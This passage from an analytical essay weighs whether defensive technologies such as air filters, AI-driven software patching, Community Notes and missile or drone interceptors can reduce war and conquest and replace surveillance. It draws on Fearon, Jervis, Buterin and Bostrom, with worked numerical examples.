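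Some rivals have agreed to limits that made it harder for either to attack the other. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's fleet was then too small to win a battle far from home, while the American fleet would have had to cross the ocean without strong bases. Each country could feel fairly safe until Japan set out to expand. The distance between them protected both only because their governments had negotiated these limits, which they could do without agreeing on values.

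### Why rivals fail to settle

Fearon argues that neither fear nor an attractive prize fully explains a war, because war destroys things both sides want. Whatever division of land a war leads to, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand. He therefore asks what prevents them from reaching such a bargain, and gives two main answers. Rivals have private information about their strength and resolve, which they have reason to misrepresent. They also face commitment problems, where both would prefer a bargain to war but at least one would later have an incentive to break it.

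An advantage in striking first creates a commitment problem. Suppose the river towns are dividing a valley worth 1 to each. The strict town wins the whole valley with probability p₁ if it attacks first, and with probability p₂ if its neighbours do. Each side loses c if there is a war. The strict town will keep the peace if its share x is at least p₁ − c, and its neighbours will if x is at most p₂ + c.

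| Strict town's chance if it attacks first (p₁) | Its chance if the neighbours attack first (p₂) | Cost of war to each (c) | Shares that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.15 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.05 | none |

Half the possible divisions of the valley keep the peace when defenders have the advantage, but none do when attackers have a large enough advantage. Both towns would then still prefer a fair division to war, but neither could trust the other to keep to it.

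The last row shows how some kinds of protection can make peace impossible in this example. Better medicine or shelters could cut the cost of war from 0.15 to 0.05 while leaving each side's chance of victory unchanged. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, names medicine and effective missile defence among the innovations that could make war more likely by lowering that cost for everyone. Buterin's tools protect people from harm, which is good in itself, but a tool that keeps people alive may do nothing to stop an army from taking their town.

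Defence gives the strict town more room for error, although the town still doesn't know how determined its neighbours are. If the town demands 0.56 of the valley, it starts a war when the acceptable shares run from 0.45 to 0.55, but not when defence has widened that range to between 0.25 and 0.75. Some defences also create new secrets. Fearon points out that a state may lose the advantage of its plan by explaining how it would win, so it may have to hide the strength that would persuade its rival to settle.

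Defence can also help with preventive war, in which a declining power attacks before its rival grows stronger. In Fearon's model the weaker side today cannot promise to be moderate once it is strong. Let p₁ now be the rising side's chance of winning a war this year and p₂ its chance in every later year. The declining side values next year at a fraction δ of this year, and war costs it C, counted in years of controlling everything in dispute. It attacks now if

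δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)².

Suppose δ is 0.9 and C is 5, so the right-hand side is 0.05. If the rising side's chance of victory will go from 0.3 to 0.7, the left-hand side is 0.33 and the declining side attacks. Strong fortifications can keep the same economic growth from adding much to the rising side's ability to conquer. If they mean that its chance of victory rises only from 0.3 to 0.35, the left-hand side is 0.015 and the declining side does not attack.

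Defence does less against kinds of pressure other than invasion. Fearon argues that a declining power fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no invasion. In his example, the Gulf War of 1991, nobody thought Iraq would invade the United States after taking Kuwait, but control of so much oil would have given Iraq economic leverage. A community that cannot be invaded may still fight to stop a rival from controlling goods it has to buy.

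Fearon also considers disputes over things that cannot be divided, and mentions abortion as a possible domestic example. He finds this the least convincing of his explanations, because rivals can usually trade concessions on other matters. Such disputes may matter more between communities that regard a question as sacred. Neither river town, for example, would trade away any say in how its children are raised. A defence can let the town that already decides such a question keep doing so, but it does not settle who is right.

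### What leaders believed about attack

The First World War is the standard example of fear starting a war, and it shows how leaders' beliefs about defence can create that fear. Bismarck's quick, decisive wars had convinced Europe's governments that the attacker had the advantage. By the summer of 1914, the continental powers thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation. But once the war began, trenches and machine guns stopped the advancing armies. Jervis argues that Europe could already have been in the safest of his four worlds if its leaders had understood their own weapons. Germany could have protected itself with strong defences on both fronts, and no country would have needed to rush to move first.

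Fearon thinks the advantage of striking first played a smaller part in the outbreak of war in 1914. The same governments had lived at peace with the same weapons before July, and the military case for moving first became important only late in the crisis. He thinks this advantage narrowed the range of possible settlements, so that a few threats and mobilisations were enough to rule out those that remained. Jervis concedes that his theory cannot easily explain how the powers got through several earlier crises without war. On either account, defence cannot reduce fear between rivals if nobody believes it works.

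After 1918 governments came to believe that defence had the advantage. Britain and France expected the next war to resemble the last, so they felt safe adopting a less threatening posture. This reduced the security dilemma, but Germany wanted to change the borders and looked for ways to break a stalemate. When the Allies went to war over Poland in 1939, they trusted defence so much that they never seriously considered attacking in the west while German forces were occupied in the east. Strong defences can also protect a conqueror, as in the First World War, when they made it very hard to push the German army out of France. Better defence therefore makes it harder for allies to rescue a community that cannot hold out by itself.

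### Wars between states since 1648

One famous war cannot show whether defence generally makes war rarer, especially since much of the theory came from studying that war. Fearon describes how the political scientist Stephen Van Evera made an early attempt to test the theory more widely, using Europe after 1815 and China's Warring States period. Van Evera listed more than ten ways easy conquest could lead to war, and found that the pattern of war and peace largely matched the theory's predictions.

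However, his measure of the balance included diplomacy. He counted Britain's readiness to oppose an aggressor in favour of defence. Fearon replies that this comes close to claiming that war is less likely when states act to prevent it, and that most of the theory's support from the period after 1815 comes from these judgements about British and German diplomacy. We can learn little from such evidence about whether a new technology would have the same effect.

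Fearon tried to infer the balance between offence and defence from the wars themselves. Long wars of attrition with small changes of territory would indicate that defence had the advantage, while short wars with decisive battles would indicate that offence did. He used the political scientist Jack Levy's data to compare the period before the French Revolution with the century before the First World War.

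| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | under 10 months |
| Average battle deaths per war involving a great power | 152,000 | 38,620 |

By this measure, defence was stronger in the earlier period, which had more than three times as many wars between great powers per year as the later one. Military historians agree that improved fortresses slowed advances in the earlier wars, because an army that bypassed a fortress left its supply lines exposed. Frederick the Great wrote that a prince could expect his victories to win at most a small frontier town, or some territory that was not worth the lives lost in taking it.

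This is evidence that strong defences can reduce conquest without reducing war. Fearon suggests that safety from total defeat may even have encouraged rulers to fight. When defence is strong, a king can risk an army on the frontier without risking his capital. Fearon illustrates this with a ruler who values a share x of the region at √x, so losing everything hurts him more than winning everything pleases him. If war brings total victory or total defeat with equal chances, he values it as much as holding a quarter of the region in peace. If stalemate is a third, equally likely result, war is worth almost a third of the region to him. With two such rulers, the range of divisions that both prefer to war shrinks from 0.25–0.75 to 0.32–0.68.

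Fewer conquests help peaceful pluralism, since a community that loses only a border town can usually keep its laws. But the average war in the earlier period killed about four times as many soldiers as the average war in the later one.

The comparison is limited to two periods that also differed in diplomacy, government and much else, and the later one contains just four wars between great powers. The length of a war may also be a poor guide to the balance between offence and defence. Nilsson (2012), in *Offense–Defense Balance, War Duration, and the Security Dilemma*, analysed wars from 1817 to 1992 and found that their duration did not match the theory's predictions. If he is right, Fearon's short wars may not show that offence had the advantage. But Nilsson also concludes that, when offence is strong, arms races and fear of aggression should be milder than the theory's supporters suppose.

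Other parts of the record fit the theory better. Of the 67 interstate wars since 1815 that Fearon considers, 59 were between neighbours or states separated by less than 150 miles of water. We would expect this from Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient, although neighbours also have more to quarrel about. Fearon also counts the peace between major powers after 1945 in the theory's favour, because nuclear weapons made their owners almost impossible to conquer. But wars between great powers had been growing rarer since 1495, so nuclear weapons cannot explain the whole decline.

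Two later statistical studies disagree. In *Attack and Conquer?*, Adams (2003) examined great powers and nuclear states from 1800 to 1997 and found that technology significantly predicted both attack and conquest, which she treated as separate outcomes. In *Offense-Defense Theory*, Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005) instead modelled the number of wars and militarised disputes in the international system over time. Their results cast doubt on the claim that shifts in the offence-defence balance have an important effect on either.

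The difference in design may explain part of the disagreement. A single balance for the whole world hides local differences, because the same weapon can favour the attacker on a plain and the defender in a mountain pass. Adams's approach comes closer to showing whether a particular community is safe. But her theory covers deterrence as well as offence and defence, so its success does not show how much defence achieves by itself. Her data also begin after the century of sieges that is hardest for the theory to explain.

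All these tests also depend on disputed judgements about weapons. Keir Lieber, a critic of the theory, considers such classifications subjective and inaccurate. Tanks, for example, are hard to classify. They carried the German advance through the Ardennes in 1940, yet Jervis accepts the strategist Bernard Brodie's view that a well-placed French reserve of tanks could have turned the advance into a disaster. Fearon points out that if one army learns to use a new weapon before the others do, its success shows that the army has become more powerful, and the weapon may still favour defence once everyone has learned to use it.

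The statistical evidence is too mixed to conclude that better defence will lead to fewer wars. The case that it will lead to fewer conquests is stronger, but it also relies on a limited number of wars and on disputed measures of the balance between offence and defence.

### When a shield threatens a deterrent

Nuclear weapons reverse much of this reasoning. A state cannot protect its cities from a large nuclear attack, so it relies on being able to destroy the attacker's cities in return. Jervis argues that this can be as stabilising as a strong defence. If enough of each side's weapons would survive an attack, neither side gains by striking first, and both can be safe at once.

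A missile shield over one side's cities can remove the safety that its rival gets from being able to retaliate. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 80% of the other's. The victim would have 200 left for retaliation, more than enough to deter. Now one side builds a shield that can stop 300 warheads. It would be nearly useless against a full attack, because 700 would get through, but it could stop all 200 that survived a surprise attack. The shield would therefore protect its owner best if the owner struck first, and the rival has reason to fear this even if the owner has no such plan.

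The rival could restore its deterrent by building more weapons. For 200 warheads to arrive after a surprise attack, 500 would have to survive it, so the rival would need 2,500 in total. The side with the shield would then face a much larger arsenal. The rival could instead hide or harden its existing weapons so that half survived, which would also leave 500.

This is why some supporters of arms control opposed missile defences around cities but favoured them around missile fields, as Jervis reports. A country can even benefit from protecting its rival's weapons against a first strike. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened sites. Submarines also protect missiles because they are hard to find, so weapons that hunt submarines become threatening. Missiles on submarines could destroy cities, but Jervis classes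 them as defensive in this setting because they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and were not the main means of attacking other submarines.

Jervis's classification depends on both sides accepting that a secure ability to retaliate is enough. If leaders think that a larger arsenal brings political influence, or that they could fight a limited nuclear war, they will respond to each other's missiles anyway.

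Deterrence relies on an enemy's fear of retaliation, so it offers no protection against an accidental launch or an attacker who does not care about survival. A missile shield might, which makes the wish for one understandable. A small shield need not alarm a large rival. One that could stop 30 warheads might defeat an attack by a state with 20, but 170 of the 200 surviving warheads in the example would still reach their targets. Perfect shields on both sides would also be safe, because neither country could destroy the other with missiles.

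The difficulty is getting from a small missile shield to a perfect one. Supporters who know that their country would never attack from behind its shield tend to assume that its rivals know this too. Jervis expects people to make the same mistake about anti-submarine weapons. A rival has to plan for later governments and larger shields, so a promise to stop at 30 interceptors does little to reassure it unless it can verify the number and would have time to respond to an increase.

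## What present defensive technologies can stop

Unlike missile shields, classroom air filters and repaired web browsers do not threaten anyone's ability to retaliate. The same is true of most of the tools Buterin recommends, so their value depends mainly on whether they stop enough harm at an acceptable cost. *My techno-optimism* sorts these tools into defences against disease, hacking, misleading information and physical attack. The essay gives many examples but few measurements of how well they work, and the evidence from other sources is much better in some fields than in others.

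### Airborne disease

People catch many respiratory viruses by breathing air that an infected person has breathed out. An air cleaner lowers the dose by repeatedly drawing the room's air through a filter made of fibres. A HEPA filter, the type hospitals use, catches at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across. That figure applies only to air that passes through the filter, so protection depends on how fast the machine cleans the whole room.

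In a room with well-mixed air, the amount of virus in the air is inversely proportional to the rate at which it is removed. Suppose ventilation, settling and natural decay already remove the virus as fast as three air changes per hour would. A filter that adds the equivalent of three more halves the amount of virus. The filter does little for two people talking face to face, because the virus reaches the listener before it reaches the filter. If 80% of infections happened through the shared air of rooms with such filters, and halving the virus halved the infections there, total transmission would fall by 40%.

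Far-ultraviolet lamps can clean the air quickly while people are in the room, because their light damages microbes but barely penetrates human skin. Eadie and colleagues (2022) sprayed bacteria into a room-sized chamber and found that the lamps cut the amount in the air by about 98%, equivalent to adding 184 air changes per hour. Preventing infections in an occupied building is harder, partly because people can also catch viruses elsewhere. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested an older type of germicidal lamp in Australian aged-care homes and found no significant difference in their main measure of respiratory infections, although a secondary analysis suggested a fall of about 12%.

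In Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, clean air and voluntary caution end an outbreak together. He doesn't give the number of people each case would infect, but we can fill in plausible values. Suppose that each case would normally infect 3 others, that clean air cuts this by 40%, and that 60% of people follow the advice and cut their own transmission by 80%. Each case then infects

3 × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.94

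others, and the outbreak shrinks. Without clean air, 83% of people would have to follow the advice to get the number below 1. With it, 56% are enough. Filters therefore let a society put up with far more people who refuse to cooperate, which supports Buterin's claim that better technology reduces the need for compulsion.

If clean air cuts transmission by only 30%, however, each case infects 1.09 others on average and the outbreak grows. Even at 0.94 new infections per case, it shrinks slowly. With five days between one infection and the next, 1,000 current cases would fall only to about 450 after two months, while the outbreak in *d/acc* disappears in that time. Clean air would have to cut transmission by about 64% to bring 1,000 cases down to one in two months.

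The calculation also assumes that cautious people are spread evenly through the population. If everyone in the strict river town refused masks and tests on principle, each case there would infect 1.8 others even with the filters. Buterin's defence works well when a scattered minority refuses these measures, but much less well when a whole separate community does, and peaceful pluralism is supposed to allow such communities.

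Monitoring sewage can reveal an outbreak early, because infected people shed many kinds of virus whether or not they see a doctor. If cases double every three days, an outbreak detected ten days sooner is about a tenth of the size. However, a laboratory that tests only for known viruses may miss a new one, and a warning helps only if somebody acts on it.

British and American regulators authorised their first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the delay to 100 days, and Buterin hopes for protection within a month of an outbreak's start. If cases doubled every five days, they would grow 64-fold in a month and about a million-fold in 100 days. So even if a vaccine came that quickly, other defences would have to slow the disease in the meantime.

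Mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made, might get past most of these defences. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and mirror bacteria would be made of the opposite version to the one all known organisms use. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., 2024) warned that human immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria and that the viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria could not infect them. Indoor air filters would still catch them, because filters work by size, but the bacteria might also spread through soil and water and infect animals and plants, and filters would not help there. The paper recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, but this fails if a single capable laboratory ignores it.

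A portable HEPA filter costs a few hundred dollars, but nobody knows how much it would cost to mount the attack it would have to stop, so we can't calculate an offence-defence balance for biology in money. The stronger argument for clean air is that it would reduce ordinary diseases even if nobody ever attacked.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

Computer security has more measurements, many of them from 2025 and 2026. Attackers often break into computers through mistakes in code. To fix one, a defender has to find it, write a correction (a patch), and get people to install it. AI has made finding mistakes and writing patches much faster, but it has helped less with installation.

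DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested automated repair of software flaws in a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and the seven finalists built AI systems to search 54 million lines of code without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), submitting patches in an average of 45 minutes. In the semi-final a year earlier, contestants had found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists also discovered 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied 11 patches for such flaws.

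DARPA puts the average cost at $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost of one success of any kind, which could be a proof that a flaw exists rather than a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. That figure is high partly because seven teams worked on the same flaws.

Patching 68% of the 63 flaws is impressive engineering, but the systems still left 20 unpatched. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defence gains the advantage only when few flaws remain, so this success rate may not be enough to make attacks fail.

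Mozilla thinks defenders can get close to finding every flaw. In April 2026 it released a version of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 flaws that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, had found. An earlier Anthropic model had led to 22 such fixes. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of expensive human effort looking for a single flaw. If machines can cheaply find every flaw that a skilled person could, attackers gain much less from that effort. Mozilla also argues that a browser contains a finite number of flaws, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model assumes.

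We can't tell from the 271 repairs to Firefox how many flaws remain. Mozilla concedes that as AI writes more software, the software could become too complex for people to understand, so new flaws might appear faster than anyone finds the old ones. Firefox also has a team that could drop other work to deal with the reports, which many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software cannot do.

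Anthropic's wider search shows what happens when discovery outruns repair. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. These are the figures for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
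| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers have patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had thus patched about 12% of the flaws that reached them. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Human review is another bottleneck. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in October that its "human capacity to validate these findings" was holding it back.

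Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is more critical of the programme. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, just 15 of them new since early September. The ledger probably understates progress, because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches and its own total of patches is almost three times as high. The German news site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also use the model to find flaws in their own products, and that the ledger omits the flaws they fix without announcing them.

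More worryingly, Garrity describes 34 unchecked reports from Anthropic's scanner about curl, a widely used data transfer tool. Curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of them, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as low severity. Outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so human checking seems to make a large difference. Without it, volunteers have to spend time on false alarms, and making flaws easier to find may slow the repair of serious ones.

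### From a patch to a protected computer

A patch protects a system only after someone installs it. Companies often wait for a public warning and then have to test the patch in case it breaks something else. The security company Tuskira estimates that it takes three to five months to get from a private report of a flaw to an installed fix in a large organisation, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). The estimate is built up from the separate steps, so it is weaker evidence than a record of actual installations.

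CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* describes a study by Verizon, an American telecoms company, of how more than 13,000 organisations responded to flaws that the American government knows attackers have used. In 2025 the organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Most of this happened before AI found large numbers of flaws in 2026, so AI did not create the problem of organisations installing fixes slowly.

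Attackers have become faster. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, cites VulnCheck's finding that, among flaws that attackers used, the median time between publication and the first confirmed attack was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 the year before. About 23% of these flaws came under attack on or before the day of publication. Installing fixes faster would protect many people from later attacks, but it would not help those attacked earliest.

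VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had used only 14 of them (1.3%), which is close to the rate for flaws in general. Attackers may still find uses for the newer ones. But the low rate suggests that large totals overstate both the danger and the benefit of AI discovery, since fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if someone would have used it.

Organisations that run power stations, hospitals and similar services are often the slowest to adopt new defences. Between the end of DARPA's contest and March 2026, the finalists found 83 flaws in more than 30 real software projects. But a researcher at Theori, which came third, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators thought their own staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission. Many also run unusual equipment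 that is hard to patch, so they could benefit a good deal from systems that both write and test patches.

### What AI attackers can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models attack simulated networks. In tests it published in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts and one on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI did not claim that these results would carry over to well-defended networks.

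AISI then built a harder test called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate weaknesses. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published in December. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A successful attack cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which took a median of 15.4 hours. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, which may describe a single run.

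The test favoured the attackers in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One security feature was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, AISI thinks the models could do better with a larger budget or human help. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

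We can't infer the offence-defence balance by comparing the $168 cost of a simulated break-in with the $152 cost of a success in DARPA's contest. The break-in gave the attacker control of the most sensitive part of a network, while the defender might have proved only one flaw among many. An attacker can also try several targets and needs to break into only one.

Speed in fixing flaws may matter more than price. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and reported that newer models had already exceeded this trend. If an organisation takes five months to install a fix, attackers may by then have models that can complete tasks about twice as long. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, but Verizon's median is 43 days.

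Formal verification could end part of this race. Programmers write a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, instead of searching for flaws one by one, and a computer checks the proof. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its developers completed their proof in 2009, after about 20 person-years of work on roughly 9,000 lines of code. At the same rate, the 54 million lines in DARPA's contest would take about 120,000 person-years. AI may greatly reduce the work of writing proofs. But a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to specify, and it does not help if an employee gives a password to a stranger.

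### Misleading information

A false post on social media does its harm by spreading and being believed, so a defence can try to slow it down or correct it. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, lets volunteers write corrections and rate one another's work. Buterin admires it because it favours notes that people across the political spectrum find helpful. In simplified form, its algorithm treats each rating as

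rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

If only one political camp likes a note, the last term accounts for its high ratings and its helpfulness score stays low. If people with opposed viewpoints like it, the score rises, and X shows the note once the score passes a threshold.

Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared posts that received notes with similar posts that did not. Reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over the whole life of a post. This implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposts a post would have received without a note happened before the note appeared. Chuai and colleagues (2024) studied the introduction of the system as a whole and found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts.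 The two findings are compatible, since the notes probably came too late to affect most of the spread.

Many proposed notes never win enough agreement to appear. Requiring agreement between opposed camps keeps either one from capturing the system, but it also means that notes often don't appear on the questions that divide people most. For example, neither river town would accept a note on whether a religious education harms children.

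Persuasion in private is harder to defend against, because a conversation between one person and a machine leaves no public post for volunteers to correct. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donors may have had good reasons to give, so these results don't by themselves measure harm. They do show that a skill that used to require trained people has become easy to copy, while Community Notes still depends on volunteers reaching agreement.

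### Missiles, drones and power cuts

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, tracks each rocket, predicts where it will land and fires only at those heading for places worth protecting. Israeli officials have claimed that it stops about 90% of the rockets it engages, though some outside analysts have disputed this. An interceptor costs around $50,000, while a simple rocket may cost a few hundred dollars. Suppose an attacker fires 100 rockets at $500 each and 30 of them head for a town. Firing one interceptor at each would cost $1.5 million, while the whole attack would cost $50,000.

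Measured by spending, the balance favours offence by thirty to one. Israel can afford this because it is much richer than the groups that fire the rockets, and because a rocket that lands in a town may do far more than $50,000 of damage. A poor community with a rich enemy could not rely on the same system.

How well Ukraine's air defences work depends heavily on the weapon they face. Russia's long-range attack drones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and Ukraine increasingly destroys them with small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand, so the defender can spend less than the attacker. Ballistic missiles are much faster, and stopping them usually takes a Patriot interceptor, which costs about $4 million. According to figures the Financial Times published in 2025, Ukraine stopped 37% of ballistic missiles in August but only 6% in September, after Russia apparently changed how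 the missiles flew on their final approach. Interception rates can therefore fall quickly when the attacker adapts.

Buterin thinks sturdy infrastructure is more underrated than interceptors. In *My techno-optimism*, he argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, and he credits the satellite internet service Starlink with keeping Ukraine connected. He also recommends solar panels and batteries, which let people manage without a distant power station.

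Backup limits the damage from attacks that get past air defences. Suppose 20 drones attack one power station, any hit will shut it down, and air defences stop each drone with a probability of 90%. The station has only a 12% chance of staying in operation. If 20 small sites supply the same power instead and one drone attacks each, then with the same air defences, on average two sites fail and 90% of the supply continues. Backup also helps after storms and accidents, and it gives its owner little new power to attack anybody. However, it does not stop an army from occupying the area, and it protects services better than it protects people nearby.

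### The four fields compared

The results measure different things, so a high percentage in one field does not make it safer than another with a lower one.

| Field | What defences have achieved | Cost compared with attack | Where they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne disease | Far-ultraviolet light cut bacteria in a test chamber by about 98%, but a trial of older lamps found no significant fall in infections on its main measure | A few hundred dollars for a room filter; the cost of an attack is unknown | Close contact, communities that refuse to take part, organisms with no ready countermeasure |
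| Software | AI systems patched 43 of 63 planted flaws; maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws in Anthropic's reports | $152 for a success in DARPA's contest; $168 for a simulated break-in | Too few people to check reports, and slow installation |
| Information | Notes cut later reposts by about 46%, but reposts over a post's whole life by only 12% | Volunteers' time against cheap automated persuasion | Late notes, questions on which people disagree, private conversations |
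| Physical attack | Israel claims about 90% for Iron Dome; Ukraine's monthly rate against ballistic missiles fell from 37% to 6% in 2025 | $50,000 against a few hundred for rockets; a few thousand against tens of thousands for drones | Large salvos, fast missiles, attackers who adapt |

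## Whether defence can replace surveillance and central control

All these defences let some attacks through. A society can live with that when a successful attack means a stolen password or a damaged power station, but not when one attack could kill millions. Some writers conclude that society would then have to stop attackers before they began, which would mean watching everyone. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known case for taking this possibility seriously.

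### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (technologies that do some harm). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball so far through luck rather than care.

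Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his main illustration, Bostrom supposes that anyone could instead make one from glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could hardly have kept this secret, because he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason. He expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities.

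Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, and the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it.

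He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. The last column of the table, which is not from his paper, describes what protective technology could do about each.

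| Type | Bostrom's example | Source of the damage | What protection could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | A few people with unusual motives can each do enormous harm | Stop nearly every attack or limit the harm from each |
| 2a | A safe nuclear first strike | Powerful states gain by using a devastating weapon | Keep the victim's forces safe, so that striking first gains little |
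| 2b | Much worse global warming | Very many people each do a little harm because it benefits them | Make a harmless alternative cheaper |
| 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Careful people overlook a hidden risk | Very little, because nobody expects the danger |

The last type has a milder precedent. Scientists calculated that an American nuclear test in 1954 would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

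Bostrom arrives at policing and world governance largely by ruling out the alternatives. In his view, stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Threats of punishment do not deter people who would attack even if they were certain to be caught. Censorship only delays a discovery, since somebody else can make it.

Bostrom supports protective technology. The "differential" in Buterin's d/acc goes back to a proposal Bostrom made in 2002, and his 2019 paper recommends air filtration and better monitoring of outbreaks. But he doubts that such technology is a general solution, because protection against some weapons may always be much harder to develop than the weapons themselves. Buterin and Bostrom therefore agree on much of what to build but disagree about how far it could replace control.

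### The arithmetic of rare attackers

Suppose a million people are able to build a terrible weapon, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year. On average there is one attempt a year, or a hundred in a century. If a defence blocks a fraction b of them, the chance that at least one succeeds during the century is about

1 − e^(−100 × (1 − b)).

The result depends heavily on how many people have the means.

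| Attacks blocked | Chance of a success in a century with one million capable people | With ten million capable people |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 10% |

A defence that stops 99% of attacks would be a great achievement by the standards of today's technology, but here it would probably fail within a century.

Several defences can stop more attacks than one. Two that each stop 99% of attacks would together stop 99.99%, as long as the failure of one does not make the other more likely to fail. But if one attack in a thousand uses a weapon that gets past both, the chance of a successful attack in a century, at one attack a year, rises from 1% to about 10%. Attackers look for such weapons, so it would be unwise to assume that defences fail independently.

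The police can provide one of these layers. Without other layers, they would have to prevent 99.99% of attacks to bring the risk down to 1%. If a defence stopped 99% of the attacks that the police missed, the police would need to prevent only 99% of all attacks. That is still an extremely high standard, but a society could meet it with less surveillance. Defence can therefore reduce the need for surveillance even when it cannot replace it.

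The damage from each successful attack also matters. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is an undeterrable attacker of this kind, which would be more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. If 8,000 attackers could each destroy a city of a million people, blocking 99% of them would still leave 80 cities destroyed and 80 million people dead. That is about the death toll of the Second World War, but it is 1% of humanity, well below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. If each attacker could instead release a disease that killed billions, the same defence would be almost useless.

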